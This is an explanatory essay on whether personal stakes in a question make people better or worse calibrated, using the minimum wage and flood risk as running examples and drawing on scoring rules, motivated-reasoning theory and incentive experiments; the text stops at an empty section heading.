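# Do personal stakes make people better or worse calibrated about contested empirical questions?

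## What calibration means and what counts as a stake

People often stand to gain or lose from the answer to a factual question. Psychologists, economists and political scientists study how such stakes affect people's beliefs and confidence. One standard for judging confidence is calibration, the match between how sure people say they are and how often they are right: of the claims that a well-calibrated person gives 70%, about 70% are true. Whether stakes improve or worsen calibration matters most when the evidence is disputed, because nobody can look up the answer and correct those who are wrong.

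Whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment is a contested empirical question. A restaurant owner, a cashier, a union official and an economist who has published on the subject for thirty years each have a different stake in the answer. Economists disagree about both the answer and what their own literature shows. Neumark and Shirley (2021), in *Myth or Measurement*, gathered 70 papers on the United States published since 1992 and asked most of the authors which estimate best captured their conclusion. Of the resulting estimates, 79.2% were negative, meaning that employment fell as the minimum wage rose, and 46.2% were negative and statistically significant at the 5% level. The Economic Policy Institute's *Most minimum wage studies have found little or no job loss* leaves the opposite impression. It draws on a review co-written by the economist Arindrajit Dube, in which most studies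 found either no job losses or small ones. These summaries conflict less than they seem to, since an estimate can be both negative and small. But a reader who saw only one of them would come away with a firm view that depended on which one they had read.

Personal stakes seem likely to affect people in two ways, and there are formal models of both. Someone whose income depends on the answer has a reason to read more and notice mistakes, so they should pay closer attention. They also have a reason to want a particular answer, which should distort their beliefs.

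### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, reviewed the early experiments and gave the usual definition. A person is calibrated if, over the long run, the share of true claims among those they give a certain probability equals that probability. Overconfident people give claims higher probabilities than their record supports, and underconfident people give lower ones. A single false claim given a 70% probability doesn't show that a person is miscalibrated, but if only 25 of 10,000 independent claims given 70% are true, something is wrong with the person's judgments.

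Suppose a person gives 90% to each of ten claims, and seven turn out true. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the probabilities, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower is better. Each true claim adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and each false one adds 0.9² = 0.81, for a total of 2.50. Dividing by ten gives a score of 0.25. Had the person said 70% every time, each true claim would have added 0.09 and each false one 0.49, for a score of 0.21. The meteorologist Glenn Brier, who devised the score for weather forecasts, summed the squared errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so scores in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) are twice as large. By that method, the 0.21 here would be 0.42.

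A scoring rule is a formula that pays for stated probabilities according to what turns out true, and a proper one rewards reporting one's real belief. The Brier score is proper, which takes one line to show. Someone who believes a claim with probability *p* and reports *r* expects a penalty of

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

Only the term (*r* − *p*)² depends on the report *r*, and it is zero when *r* equals the belief *p*. This is why Brier remarked that a forecaster who writes down only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, is "fooling nobody but himself".

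Saying 70% ten times is perfectly calibrated and of little use, because it gives no help in telling the seven true claims from the three false ones. It lacks resolution, which is how well a person's probabilities separate claims that turn out true from claims that turn out false. The meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out how to split the Brier score so that both qualities show up. With one probability per claim, the split is:

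Brier score = *c*(1 − *c*) + (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₜ(*r*ₜ − *c*ₜ)² − (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₜ(*c*ₜ − *c*)²

Here *c* is the share of all *N* claims that came true. Group *t* contains the *n*ₜ claims that were given probability *r*ₜ, and *c*ₜ is the share of them that came true. The term *c*(1 − *c*) depends only on the questions. The sum containing *r*ₜ − *c*ₜ is miscalibration, which raises the score, and the sum containing *c*ₜ − *c* is resolution, which lowers it. Four people judging the same ten claims might do as follows.

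| Probabilities given | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to all ten (seven true) | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 70% to all ten (seven true) | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 100% to five (all true), 40% to five (two true) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 100% to five (all true), 80% to five (two true) | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

In *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, Merkle and Hartman (2018) use "base rate judge" for someone who always states the overall frequency, like the person who says 70% throughout. Good calibration alone is therefore a weak standard. As *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) points out, calibrated forecasts are not hard to produce if they don't also need resolution.

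The bottom row is the most relevant to the effect of stakes. It describes someone who has studied the claims closely enough to sort them, but who leans towards "true" on the doubtful ones. This lean cancels nearly all the benefit of the knowledge. The person scores 0.20, against 0.21 for someone who knows only the base rate. The two expectations about interested people are therefore compatible, because a stake could raise resolution and damage calibration in the same person while barely changing their overall score.

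The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note that a statistical correction can always repair calibration after the fact but can't add resolution. Anyone who knew about the lean could read this person's 80% as 40% and recover the score of 0.12. But measuring the lean requires a long enough record, and such records are rare on disputed questions.

### What studies measure instead

Nobody can score calibration on a single unresolved question. Suppose a cashier puts the chance that a minimum wage rise will cost jobs at 20% and the restaurant owner puts it at 80%. Scoring their calibration would mean comparing those numbers with the proportion of such claims that turn out to be true, and one unresolved claim provides no proportion. Even once it is resolved, one result is far too few to judge either person's calibration. Most research on stakes therefore measures something closely related to calibration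 instead.

Accuracy, the share of questions a person gets right, is the simplest substitute for calibration. It can show whether people with a stake know more, but not whether their confidence matches their knowledge, and the two can change independently. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a 1962 experiment in which the psychologist Stuart Oskamp had students judge from personality-test profiles whether hospital patients were psychiatric or medical cases. Oskamp trained some students in the task, and they improved from 67% to 73% correct while their average confidence stayed at 78%. He trained others in calibration, and they lowered their confidence from 78% to 74% but got no more answers right. Both groups became better calibrated, but a study that recorded only accuracy would have missed the second group's improvement.

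Short questionnaires can also make a whole sample look overconfident. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that an experimenter who asks many people a few questions may happen to choose ones that mislead nearly everyone, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Surveys on disputed policy facts usually have thousands of respondents and only a handful of questions.

Other researchers measure how far a stake shifts people's answers toward the one that suits them. They give some people a stake, often at random, and compare their answers with those of people who have none. Random assignment makes this the best evidence that the stake itself changed the answers, but the change doesn't necessarily make calibration worse. If people gave each claim in a set a 50% chance of being true, and 70% of the claims were true, a stake that pushed their estimates up to 70% would improve their calibration.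 It would still bias them, and the same bias might worsen their calibration on the next set of claims.

Surveys more often measure disagreement between interested parties, such as the partisan gap, which is the difference between the answers that supporters of rival parties give to the same factual question. Two people can disagree about every claim and both be calibrated. In the table, the person who says 70% throughout and the person who says 100% or 40% never give the same number, yet neither is miscalibrated. Disagreement shows that at least one side is miscalibrated only when their average answers over the same set of claims differ. If one camp averages 80% and the other 40%, at least one average must differ from the share of claims that are true. The gap alone is not enough to tell which camp is miscalibrated, or whether interest caused the gap. The camps may have seen different information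 or started from different priors. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a new piece of evidence.

### Accuracy, outcome and advocacy stakes

A person can have three kinds of stake in a question, and each should affect belief differently. An accuracy stake is what a person loses by holding a wrong belief. An outcome stake is what a person gains if a particular answer is true. An advocacy stake is what a person gains if other people accept a particular answer.

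A woman who owns a house on a flood plain and may sell it has three stakes in the question of how likely the river is to flood it in the next ten years. She has an accuracy stake because she must decide whether to buy insurance and raise the electrical sockets. If she underestimates the risk, she may lose her savings, and if she overestimates it, she wastes money on precautions, so this stake gives her no reason to favour a particular answer. She has an outcome stake because she is better off if the risk really is low, whatever anyone believes about it. She also has an advocacy stake because the price she can get depends on what buyers believe, so she benefits if they think the risk is low, even if it is high.

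One of her stakes can change without the others. Full insurance would remove most of her outcome stake but leave her advocacy stake in place. When the sale goes through, she loses all three, and the buyer takes on the first two. An estate agent working on commission has mainly an advocacy stake. An insurer that has yet to set its premium has mainly an accuracy stake, but once it has sold the policy, it would much prefer the river to stay low. Similarly, a person deciding how to bet wants to know which side is right, but after placing the bet hopes to have picked the winner.

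The minimum wage creates similar stakes. A cashier who is about to get a legally required rise has an outcome stake in the rise not eliminating jobs. A restaurant owner who opposes the rise has an advocacy stake in voters believing that it will eliminate jobs. The same owner also has an accuracy stake in predicting how the rise will affect the business when deciding how many people to hire next year.

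An advocacy stake can change what people say without changing what they believe, and a calibration record does not show whether their beliefs changed too. In 1951, eight professional forecasters in Salt Lake City gave probabilities of rain in 1,095 forecasts, and across most of the range these probabilities were too high. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest this was because people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about being caught without one in the rain. The forecasters may have known the true odds quite well and reported higher ones to avoid complaints.

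Paying for accuracy does not always get around this, because outcome stakes interfere with scoring rules. The proof that the Brier score is proper assumes that a person cares only about the expected payment. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, add a no-stakes condition, which requires that the person have no other interest in whether the event happens. If that condition fails, and the person does not value every extra dollar equally, the best report can differ from the real belief. Suppose a researcher uses a scoring rule to pay the homeowner for her flood forecast. A high stated probability earns her more if there is a flood, when she has lost her house and needs the money. If she is cautious, she would state a slightly higher probability than she believes, as a kind of insurance. This could hide wishful thinking (judging an outcome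 more likely because one wants it, or less likely because one fears it) that had lowered the probability she really believes. Armantier and Treich (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs*, worked out such distortions for all proper scoring rules and all risk-averse people, and ran experiments on them. They concluded that the rules may fail to recover honest beliefs in many ordinary settings.

Elaborate payment schemes also have a practical drawback. According to 190researchblog, in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared two such schemes with simply asking people, unpaid, what they thought. Participants found the schemes harder to follow, and the schemes did not always produce better data.

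### What makes a question contested

Many questions are hard without being contested. A contested empirical question combines ambiguous evidence, slow or absent feedback, and organised disagreement.

Evidence is ambiguous when competent people can analyse the same facts and reach different answers. In April 2024 California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains to $20 an hour. Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, estimated that pay rose by about 7% and analysed employment in 32 ways. For each 1% that the policy added to wages, the estimates ranged from a 0.29% fall in employment to a 0.26% rise. At a 7% wage increase, that is very roughly 2% fewer jobs to 2% more. *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* uses the same two official data sets and estimates a job loss of about 3.5% after two years.

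Such differences often come from choices that are each defensible. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, re-examined the methods behind two prominent findings of little job loss. According to City Journal's *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* (2026), one point of dispute is whether to measure employment relative to a state's population. Dividing by population corrects for people leaving the state for unrelated reasons, but it hides part of the effect if they left because the higher minimum wage put them out of work. Someone who wants a particular answer can find a respectable reason for the choice that produces it, and may not realize they were looking for one.

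People discover that they are overconfident through feedback. Weather forecasters get it the next day, and in a year of United States Weather Bureau rain forecasts from 1967–68, the stated probabilities for the nearest period missed the observed frequencies by only 0.03 on average. No comparable check exists for the minimum wage, because a restaurant owner can never observe how many staff there would have been without the rise. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, showed that without feedback, even a perfectly consistent judge can expect to be well calibrated on a set of similar events only by regarding them as independent of one another. Claims about what higher minimum wages did in California, Seattle and New Jersey are hardly independent, because they depend on the same view of how employers behave. A person who has that view wrong will probably be wrong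 about all of them.

Groups with an advocacy stake organise disagreement by collecting and circulating evidence. Business for Fair Minimum Wage's *Business and Minimum Wage Research Summary* (2026) presents studies in which higher minimums did not harm employment, including a comparison of four states that nearly doubled their minimum with 20 that kept the federal $7.25. On the other side, Fox News' *Economists warn $30 minimum wage could kill jobs, spike prices* covers an Employment Policies Institute survey in which many economists expected steep increases to put low-wage workers out of work. A $30 minimum could easily have different effects from a rise to $14, so both campaigns can cite real research without contradicting each other. Neumark and Shirley were not surprised that advocates stress the studies that suit them. They also point to a 2015 poll of prominent economists on whether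 a $15 federal minimum would substantially reduce low-wage employment, in which the answers were spread almost evenly around "uncertain". A cashier or restaurant owner who studies the question harder is likely to find that people who want a particular answer have already sorted much of the evidence.

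## Theories of how stakes should affect belief

Economists' models of information gathering assume that learning takes time people could use for other things. A restaurant owner, for example, would need months to read all the research on minimum wages. People in these models study a question until preventing more mistakes is no longer worth another hour of work. Someone with more to lose by being wrong should therefore study longer and end up knowing more, so stakes can only help. In other models, people can also benefit from believing a particular answer, and some stakes make their beliefs more accurate while others make them less accurate.

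### Why people with more to lose should know more

*Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) reviews a widely used version of the costly-information model, which the economist Christopher Sims introduced in 2003. It assumes that people could find out anything but that paying attention takes effort. A person decides how much attention to pay, updates their beliefs correctly on whatever they notice, and then acts. If every payoff doubles while attention takes the same effort, the person pays closer attention and their choices fit the facts better.

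The simplest case is a claim that is as likely to be true as false. Let *k* be the value of a correct answer and λ the price of attention. With Sims's measure of effort, the person answers correctly with probability

*e*^(*k*/λ) / (1 + *e*^(*k*/λ)).

The person is right 73% of the time when the stake *k* equals λ, 88% when it is twice λ and 95% when it is three times λ. Because they update correctly, their confidence rises with their accuracy. When *k* is twice λ, for example, they are 88% sure of their answers and right 88% of the time. They are perfectly calibrated at every stake, so a higher stake improves their resolution rather than their calibration.

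*The comparative statics of persuasion* (2022) proves that raising the stakes leads people to learn more when there are only two possibilities, but finds that a similar result is unlikely to hold in general when there are more. For example, a restaurant owner unsure whether a higher minimum wage will reduce jobs, reduce hours or do neither might respond to higher stakes by studying the effect on hours more and the effect on jobs less.

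The same reasoning explains why people may know little about policies that affect them greatly. In *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy*, the economist Bryan Caplan considers a voter who, after an hour studying politicians' records, would switch to a candidate whose policies would leave the voter $100 better off. The hour is worth $100 multiplied by the chance that one vote decides the election, which is practically nothing, so the voter has little reason to study. Economists call this rational ignorance. In the figures Caplan cites, 94% of American adults knew that a president's term lasts four years, but only 52% knew that each state has two senators. A cashier whose job depends on the minimum wage has a large outcome stake in its effects but, as a voter, almost no accuracy stake.

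The main objection to these models is that they leave out the bias people worry about in interested parties. The agents in them don't prefer one answer to another, so their mistakes don't systematically favor any answer.

### Skin in the game, and the standpoint of those harmed

A popular argument holds that people should listen only to forecasters with "skin in the game", meaning those who lose something when they are wrong. In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, Taleb and Sandis (2013) argue that such stakes discourage dishonesty. A builder knows more about a house's foundations than the client does and can hide a weakness there, so they admire Hammurabi's law, which condemned a builder to death if the house collapsed and killed its owner. They also argue that stakes remove people who perform badly. Bad drivers eventually end up off the road, and unskilled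 forecasters who bet on their own forecasts eventually go bankrupt, whereas academic economists can be wrong for decades as long as journals publish them. When bad forecasters leave, the average quality of forecasters rises, even if no individual improves.

The filter works only when losses are frequent and easy to trace, which they rarely are on contested questions. It also selects for profit rather than calibration. Taleb and Sandis point out that people who bet don't mind being wrong most of the time if their wins are large enough. People also often choose how much risk to expose themselves to. Taleb and Sandis concede in a footnote that overconfident chief executives invest heavily in their own companies and take more risk as a result. They reply that exposure is necessary even where it isn't sufficient, and that executives who misjudge risk are more likely to ruin themselves.

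Skin in the game is also rarely a pure accuracy stake. Taleb and Sandis want forecasters to disclose their investments instead of their opinions, but anyone who already owns shares has an outcome stake in the price rising and an advocacy stake in other people expecting it to rise.

Standpoint epistemology gives a different reason to expect insight from people with a stake. Feminist philosophers, including Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding, developed it from Marxist ideas about class. They argue that people harmed by a social arrangement may come to understand it better than those who benefit from it, because they have to understand the people with power over them and have less reason to see the arrangement as natural. A cashier, for example, knows whether the manager responded to the last wage rise by trimming shifts or demanding faster work, changes that a count of jobs would not show. Standpoint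 theorists generally think people have to work for such insight, by comparing their experiences and thinking critically about them.

The main objection is that harm also gives people a motive to believe the worst of an arrangement, and shows them only some of the facts. The standpoint claim is therefore more convincing about how an arrangement works from the inside than about what would have happened without it, because the cashier can't observe that any better than the restaurant owner can.

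### Why wanting an answer should distort belief

The standard psychological account of motivated reasoning is Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). It distinguishes accuracy goals, which are wishes to reach the right conclusion, whatever it is, from directional goals, which are wishes to reach a particular conclusion. Kunda argued that both affect which memories, beliefs and rules of reasoning people bring to a question. People with an accuracy goal use the ones they consider most appropriate, while people with a directional goal use the ones most likely to yield the answer they want. An accuracy stake should produce an accuracy goal, and outcome and advocacy stakes should produce directional ones.

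Some of the evidence Kunda reviewed bears directly on calibration. The psychologists Tetlock and Kim had people read strangers' answers to a personality test, and warned some of the readers that they would have to justify their judgments. Those they warned predicted the strangers' other answers more accurately and were less overconfident. In related experiments, the warning made no difference if it came after people had read the evidence but before they made their judgments, which suggests that an accuracy goal works by making people read more carefully. An accuracy goal doesn't help people who know no better method, and it can hurt those who trust a bad one. In another experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions relied more on irrelevant details.

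Kunda argued that directional goals have limits too, because people accept the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. A student who wants to expect good grades may remember past successes more readily than failures, and may invent a theory about why their personality suits academic work. The student doesn't notice that a different wish would have brought up different memories. If Kunda is right, directional goals should distort beliefs most on contested questions, where a person can find respectable evidence for almost any answer.

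Kunda's review of accuracy goals covered people who had no reason to prefer one conclusion, whereas most people with a personal stake want both to be accurate and to reach a particular conclusion. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, think it best to treat these goals as separate, so that someone can hold both strongly at once. Other researchers place them at opposite ends of one scale. Researchers also disagree about whether a material interest is enough to bias people. A coffee drinker who dismisses a study on the dangers of coffee may be protecting a daily pleasure or an identity as a coffee drinker. If the bias comes from protecting an identity, a purely financial stake should distort belief less than economic models imply.

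Those models mostly explain bias by the pleasure of looking forward to things. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, assume that people feel better now if they expect good things later. The people in their model hold whatever beliefs make them happiest on average over their lives, counting both the pleasure of optimism and the harm from the bad decisions it leads to. A little optimism usually makes them happier overall, because the pleasure grows in proportion to the bias, while the harm grows roughly with its square and is negligible when the bias is small.

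Brunnermeier and Parker suggest that people approach a problem optimistically, then think harder about the odds if a mistake would have serious consequences, without being aware of their own bias. In their model, people can exaggerate the chance of something possible but cannot believe in something impossible. For example, they may expect to win the lottery, but only if they have a ticket. Brunnermeier and Parker also discuss an earlier model by the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens, in which comforting beliefs have more serious consequences. Workers who have taken a hazardous job play down its dangers and may then fail to invest in safety equipment.

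People can still be inaccurate when false beliefs do them serious harm. In *Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking*, Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao (2026) found that stock analysts react too little to news when they forecast a company's earnings and too much when they forecast its capital spending. The same analysts make both errors about the same companies. In their model, analysts get pleasure from distorting their beliefs about how precise their information is. They overreact when this distortion does them little harm and underreact when it does them a lot.

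Caplan applied a similar idea to politics. Rational ignorance explains why voters know little, but not why they are so sure of themselves or why their errors lean the same way. Caplan believed a survey comparing the public with economists had shown that voters' errors do lean the same way, whereas random errors would largely cancel out across millions of voters. Caplan (2001), in *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality*, therefore treated irrationality as a good that people consume more of when they lose less by it. A doctor might like to believe that drinking doesn't affect surgery, but acting on that belief would bring lawsuits. The same doctor can hold absurd views about trade and vote on them without personal consequences.

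In Caplan's example, tariffs would cost every voter $1,000, but believing in tariffs gives each voter $10 worth of satisfaction. A voter's expected loss from holding the belief is $1,000 times the chance of casting the deciding vote, so the satisfaction outweighs the loss whenever that chance is below 1%. The chance is far lower than that in a large election, so each voter has little financial incentive to be right about tariffs, even with $1,000 at stake in the policy. Everyone therefore believes in tariffs, the tariffs pass, and each voter ends up $990 worse off.

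*Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), a reply to Caplan, raises the simpler possibility that people are ignorant rather than irrational. It describes a conference where economists agreed that foreign aid was disastrous, then suggested unsavoury motives for the Scandinavians who kept supporting it. Perhaps the Scandinavians just didn't know the economists' arguments. Caplan's theory also requires people to have some accurate sense of the consequences of their errors. It is hard to see how the doctor could know the consequences of believing that drink is harmless without suspecting that it isn't.

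False beliefs can also help people persuade others. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* that self-deception evolved for this purpose. Liars may give themselves away, and lying takes mental effort. People who believe what they are saying avoid both problems, and others may punish them less if the truth comes out. An estate agent who believes that a house will never flood should find it easier to sell. This theory of advocacy stakes predicts bias even in people who take no comfort from the belief.

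The psychologist Steven Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, accepts the theory where there is an audience to fool, but not where optimism is supposed to serve as private motivation. If a venture is worth trying at a 35% chance of success, a person who acts only on chances above 50% will wrongly pass it up. Evolution could have corrected this by making the person overestimate the chance, but lowering the threshold to 30% would have been better, because it keeps the estimate accurate for other decisions that may depend on it. This objection is less damaging to Brunnermeier and Parker's model, in which people are optimistic because they enjoy it.

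### An illustrative model

A very simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows how the stakes pull against each other. A person's evidence supports giving a claim probability *p*. The person picks the belief *b* that maximises

*s*·*b* − *c*(*b* − *p*)².

The outcome stake *s* is what the person gains from each unit of extra belief in the welcome answer. The accuracy stake *c* determines how quickly losses mount as belief moves away from the evidence. The penalty has the same form as the Brier score's penalty for misreporting, so *c* could be the size of an accuracy incentive. The best choice is where the derivative, *s* − 2*c*(*b* − *p*), equals zero, which gives

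*b* = *p* + *s*/(2*c*),

provided that the result lies between 0 and 1. Take a cashier who hopes that a wage rise won't cost any jobs, and whose evidence puts the chance of that at 0.4.

| Outcome stake *s* | Accuracy stake *c* | Belief *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.50 |

The effect of higher stakes therefore depends on which stake rises. Doubling both leaves the belief unchanged, regardless of the particular formula, because doubling all the gains and losses never changes which choice is best. In practice, the two stakes often rise together. If a house on a flood plain is worth twice as much, its owner has twice as much to gain from a low risk and may also have twice as much to lose by taking the wrong precautions. A researcher who compared the owners of cheap and expensive houses might find the same bias in both groups and wrongly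 conclude that stakes don't matter.

The owner's advocacy stake is her gain from persuading buyers. If she can convince them only to the extent that she has convinced herself, this gain adds to *s* and raises *b*. If she is a good liar, it changes what she tells them but not what she believes.

So far *p* has been fixed, but effort can improve it. Suppose that 40% of a set of claims are true, and that a person who cannot tell them apart has an outcome stake of 0.2 and an accuracy stake of 1. The person believes each claim at 0.5, for a Brier score of 0.25. When both stakes double, the person studies harder, because an hour of study is no more of a burden than before. They sort the claims into two equal groups, one with 70% true and the other with 10% true. They still lean upwards by 0.1, believing claims in the first group at 0.8 and those in the second at 0.2, so their calibration is no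 better. But their resolution has improved, and their Brier score falls to 0.16.

### Predictions that separate the theories

*Priors and Desires* (Mayraz, 2011) proposes a model in which, unlike in some other theories, the accuracy stake affects bias only indirectly. Wanting something to be true acts like an extra piece of evidence for it. If a wish doubled the odds, for instance, it would raise a 40% belief to 57% but a 95% belief only to 97%, so people would be most biased where they were most uncertain. Higher accuracy stakes would reduce bias only by encouraging people to get more information. If there were no more information to get, a larger payment for accuracy would not reduce bias, and in an experiment in *Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz, 2011), the size of the payment indeed made no difference.

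Researchers can separate these theories by changing one stake at a time and leaving the others alone.

| Theory | Raise the accuracy stake | Raise the outcome stake | Raise the advocacy stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly information | More knowledge | No change | No change |
| Kunda's motivated reasoning | More careful reasoning, if people know a better method | More bias, if they can justify it | More bias, if they can justify it |
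| Optimal expectations and rational irrationality | Less bias | More bias | Not covered |
| Desires as evidence | Less bias, if there is more to learn | More bias | Not covered |
| Self-deception to persuade others | Not specified | No change without an audience | More bias |

The timing of a reward for accuracy provides another test. If the reward reduces bias only when people hear about it before reading the evidence, it probably works by making them pay more attention, as in the experiments that Kunda reviewed. If it also reduces bias when they hear about it afterwards, they must have been able to answer more accurately without new information, either by reconsidering what they had read or by reporting what they already believed.

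### Whether biased belief needs self-deception

Philosophers disagree about whether people who deceive themselves know the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes the traditional view that deceiving oneself resembles deceiving someone else, so self-deceivers know the truth and intentionally get themselves to believe the opposite. That seems to require believing a claim and its denial at once, and being fooled by a trick while knowing how it works. Some philosophers respond by dividing the mind into parts that can hide information from each other. Others argue that the deception can take place over time. For example, an official who destroys incriminating records and plants false ones might forget having done so and believe the forgeries a year later.

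The philosopher Alfred Mele thinks most cases are simpler. On his account, it is enough for self-deception that a desire biases how people treat evidence and leads them to a false belief, even though their evidence as a whole counts against it. A mother who badly wants her daughter not to have learning difficulties may misread the signs without ever having concluded that the difficulties exist. Critics ask why people then aren't biased about everything they care about. Mele answers that people are sensitive to how much they would lose from different mistakes. A chocolate lover may lose little by wrongly believing that a favourite brand treats its farmers well, but would lose a pleasure by wrongly believing that it exploits them. The accuracy stake is therefore part of Mele's explanation, much as it is for Caplan and for Brunnermeier and Parker. Pinker would call the chocolate lover biased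 rather than self-deceived, unless an accurate belief was also present somewhere in the mind.

Some people may see no need to deceive themselves about their biases, because they approve of them. In *Believe What You Will*, Jettinghoff (2025) asked people what should guide factual beliefs. Many approved of letting social, emotional and especially moral goals play a part, whereas Kunda had assumed that people want to think of themselves as objective. Only participants who approved of social and emotional bias showed a self-serving bias. An unconscious mechanism therefore looks less necessary, but approval of bias can't be the full explanation. When they had a moral motive, even participants who said they cared only about evidence were more willing to count an anecdote as evidence if it suited them.

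Jettinghoff also addressed the objection that much apparent bias is ordinary good reasoning. A person with a strong prior is right to doubt a single study that contradicts it, so scepticism about unwelcome findings is weak evidence of bias. But participants also counted anecdotes and the opinions of non-experts as evidence when these favoured their side, which is harder to defend.

This dispute affects what researchers should expect from paying people to be accurate. A large enough payment could lead someone who holds both an accurate belief and a convenient one to report the accurate one. But it cannot improve the answer of someone who never looked at the unwelcome evidence before the payment was offered.

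## Experiments that pay people for correct answers

The most direct way to give people a stake in being accurate is to pay them for correct answers. Economists have done this with problems where people have no preferred answer, so the money can affect only how hard they think. Political scientists and psychologists have done it with questions where people want the answer to make their own party look good. Together, these experiments help separate errors caused by too little effort, answers people give but don't believe, and mistaken beliefs they sincerely hold.

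### A month's income for a right answer

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 university students in Nairobi problems that most people get wrong because of four well-known errors: ignoring how common something is, shifting an estimate towards an irrelevant number, misjudging which cards could disprove an if-then rule, and trusting the first answer that comes to mind. Each student first answered two questions with no bonus, then two questions about a different error with a bonus for a correct answer. The researchers randomly assigned each session a bonus of either 130 Kenyan shillings ($1.30), a normal sum for a laboratory experiment, or 13,000 shillings ($130), more than the median student's monthly income.

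One problem concerns a 40-year-old woman whose routine mammogram is positive. One percent of women screened at her age have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of the women who have it and for 9.6% of those who don't. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, as do about 95 of the 990 women without cancer. The woman's chance of having cancer is 8 in 103, or about 7.8%. Most people give a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is.

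Students who got this task answered both this problem and a similar one about car accidents. One used percentages, and the other used counts of people and a diagram. On the percentage problem, students with the small bonus spent an average of 303 seconds, and 11% of their answers came within five points of the correct figure. Students with the large bonus spent an average of 445 seconds, and about 8% of their answers came that close, but this drop in accuracy could be due to chance. On the count problem, which was easier, the large bonus raised the average time from 369 to 560 seconds and the share of correct answers from 25% to about 33%, but this gain in accuracy could also be due to chance.

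Across all the tasks, the large bonus made students spend about 40% longer on each question. Their accuracy clearly improved only on the trick questions, where correct answers rose from 38% to 48%. One of these asks what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The answer is 5. Most people think of 10, but anyone who checks it will see that it doesn't work. Checking is less useful to someone who doesn't know how to combine the percentages in the mammogram problem. Enke and colleagues found that an extra minute of work was associated with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of a correct answer.

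This result fits poorly with the costly-information models, which correctly predict that people with more to gain are more attentive but assume that attention then produces accuracy. Kunda's caveat that an accuracy goal doesn't help people who know no better method fits the results more closely. Specialists also expected a stronger effect. Enke and colleagues asked 68 researchers, most of them experimental economists, to predict the results. On average, the researchers expected performance to improve by 25% between no bonus and the small one, and by another 25% between the small bonus and the large one.

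Students also remained overconfident when offered the large bonus. At the end, they rated their confidence in their answers from 0 to 7. Their ratings averaged 5.3 on the problems about how common something is, although about four in five of those answers were wrong. Confidence barely changed with the size of the bonus. The ratings aren't probabilities, so they can't measure calibration exactly, but if neither accuracy nor confidence changed much, calibration can't have changed much either.

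### How gains and losses shift confidence

Money can also change confidence without changing the answer. The neuroscientist Maël Lebreton and colleagues showed this in 2018 with a task in which people judged which of two patterns had the stronger contrast and then rated how sure they were. *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* adapts one version of the task for a brain scanner. In that version, people learned the stakes only after choosing, so the stakes could not affect their choice. A right answer won points on some trials, a wrong answer lost points on others, and on the rest nothing depended on the answer. People were still surer of themselves when they could gain and less sure when they could lose.

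This pattern suggests that good prospects make people feel surer in general, and bad prospects make them feel less sure. If so, a possible loss would improve calibration among people who are already overconfident, and a possible gain would worsen it. Wishful thinking doesn't explain the pattern well, because someone who will lose points for a wrong answer has as much reason to hope they were right as someone who will win points for a correct one, yet their confidence moved in opposite directions.

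In one experiment in *Contextual influence on confidence judgments in human reinforcement learning*, people were more confident when learning to obtain gains than when learning to avoid losses, even though they chose equally well in both cases and were paid to report their confidence honestly. They learned by trial and error which options brought better results, and could earn up to three bonuses of 5 euros for stating accurately how likely they were to be right. A computer drew a random probability, and if it was higher than the stated one, the person played a lottery with that chance of winning. Otherwise, the person won if their answer was correct. Under these rules, misstating their confidence could lower their chance of winning but never raise it.

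*Feeling lucky?* reports that in earlier research, rewarding people for accurate confidence improved their resolution, which is how well their confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. It also made their confidence more biased. Rewarding accuracy alone can therefore help people sort claims while making their overall level of confidence worse, as seemed possible in theory.

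### Paying partisans for correct answers

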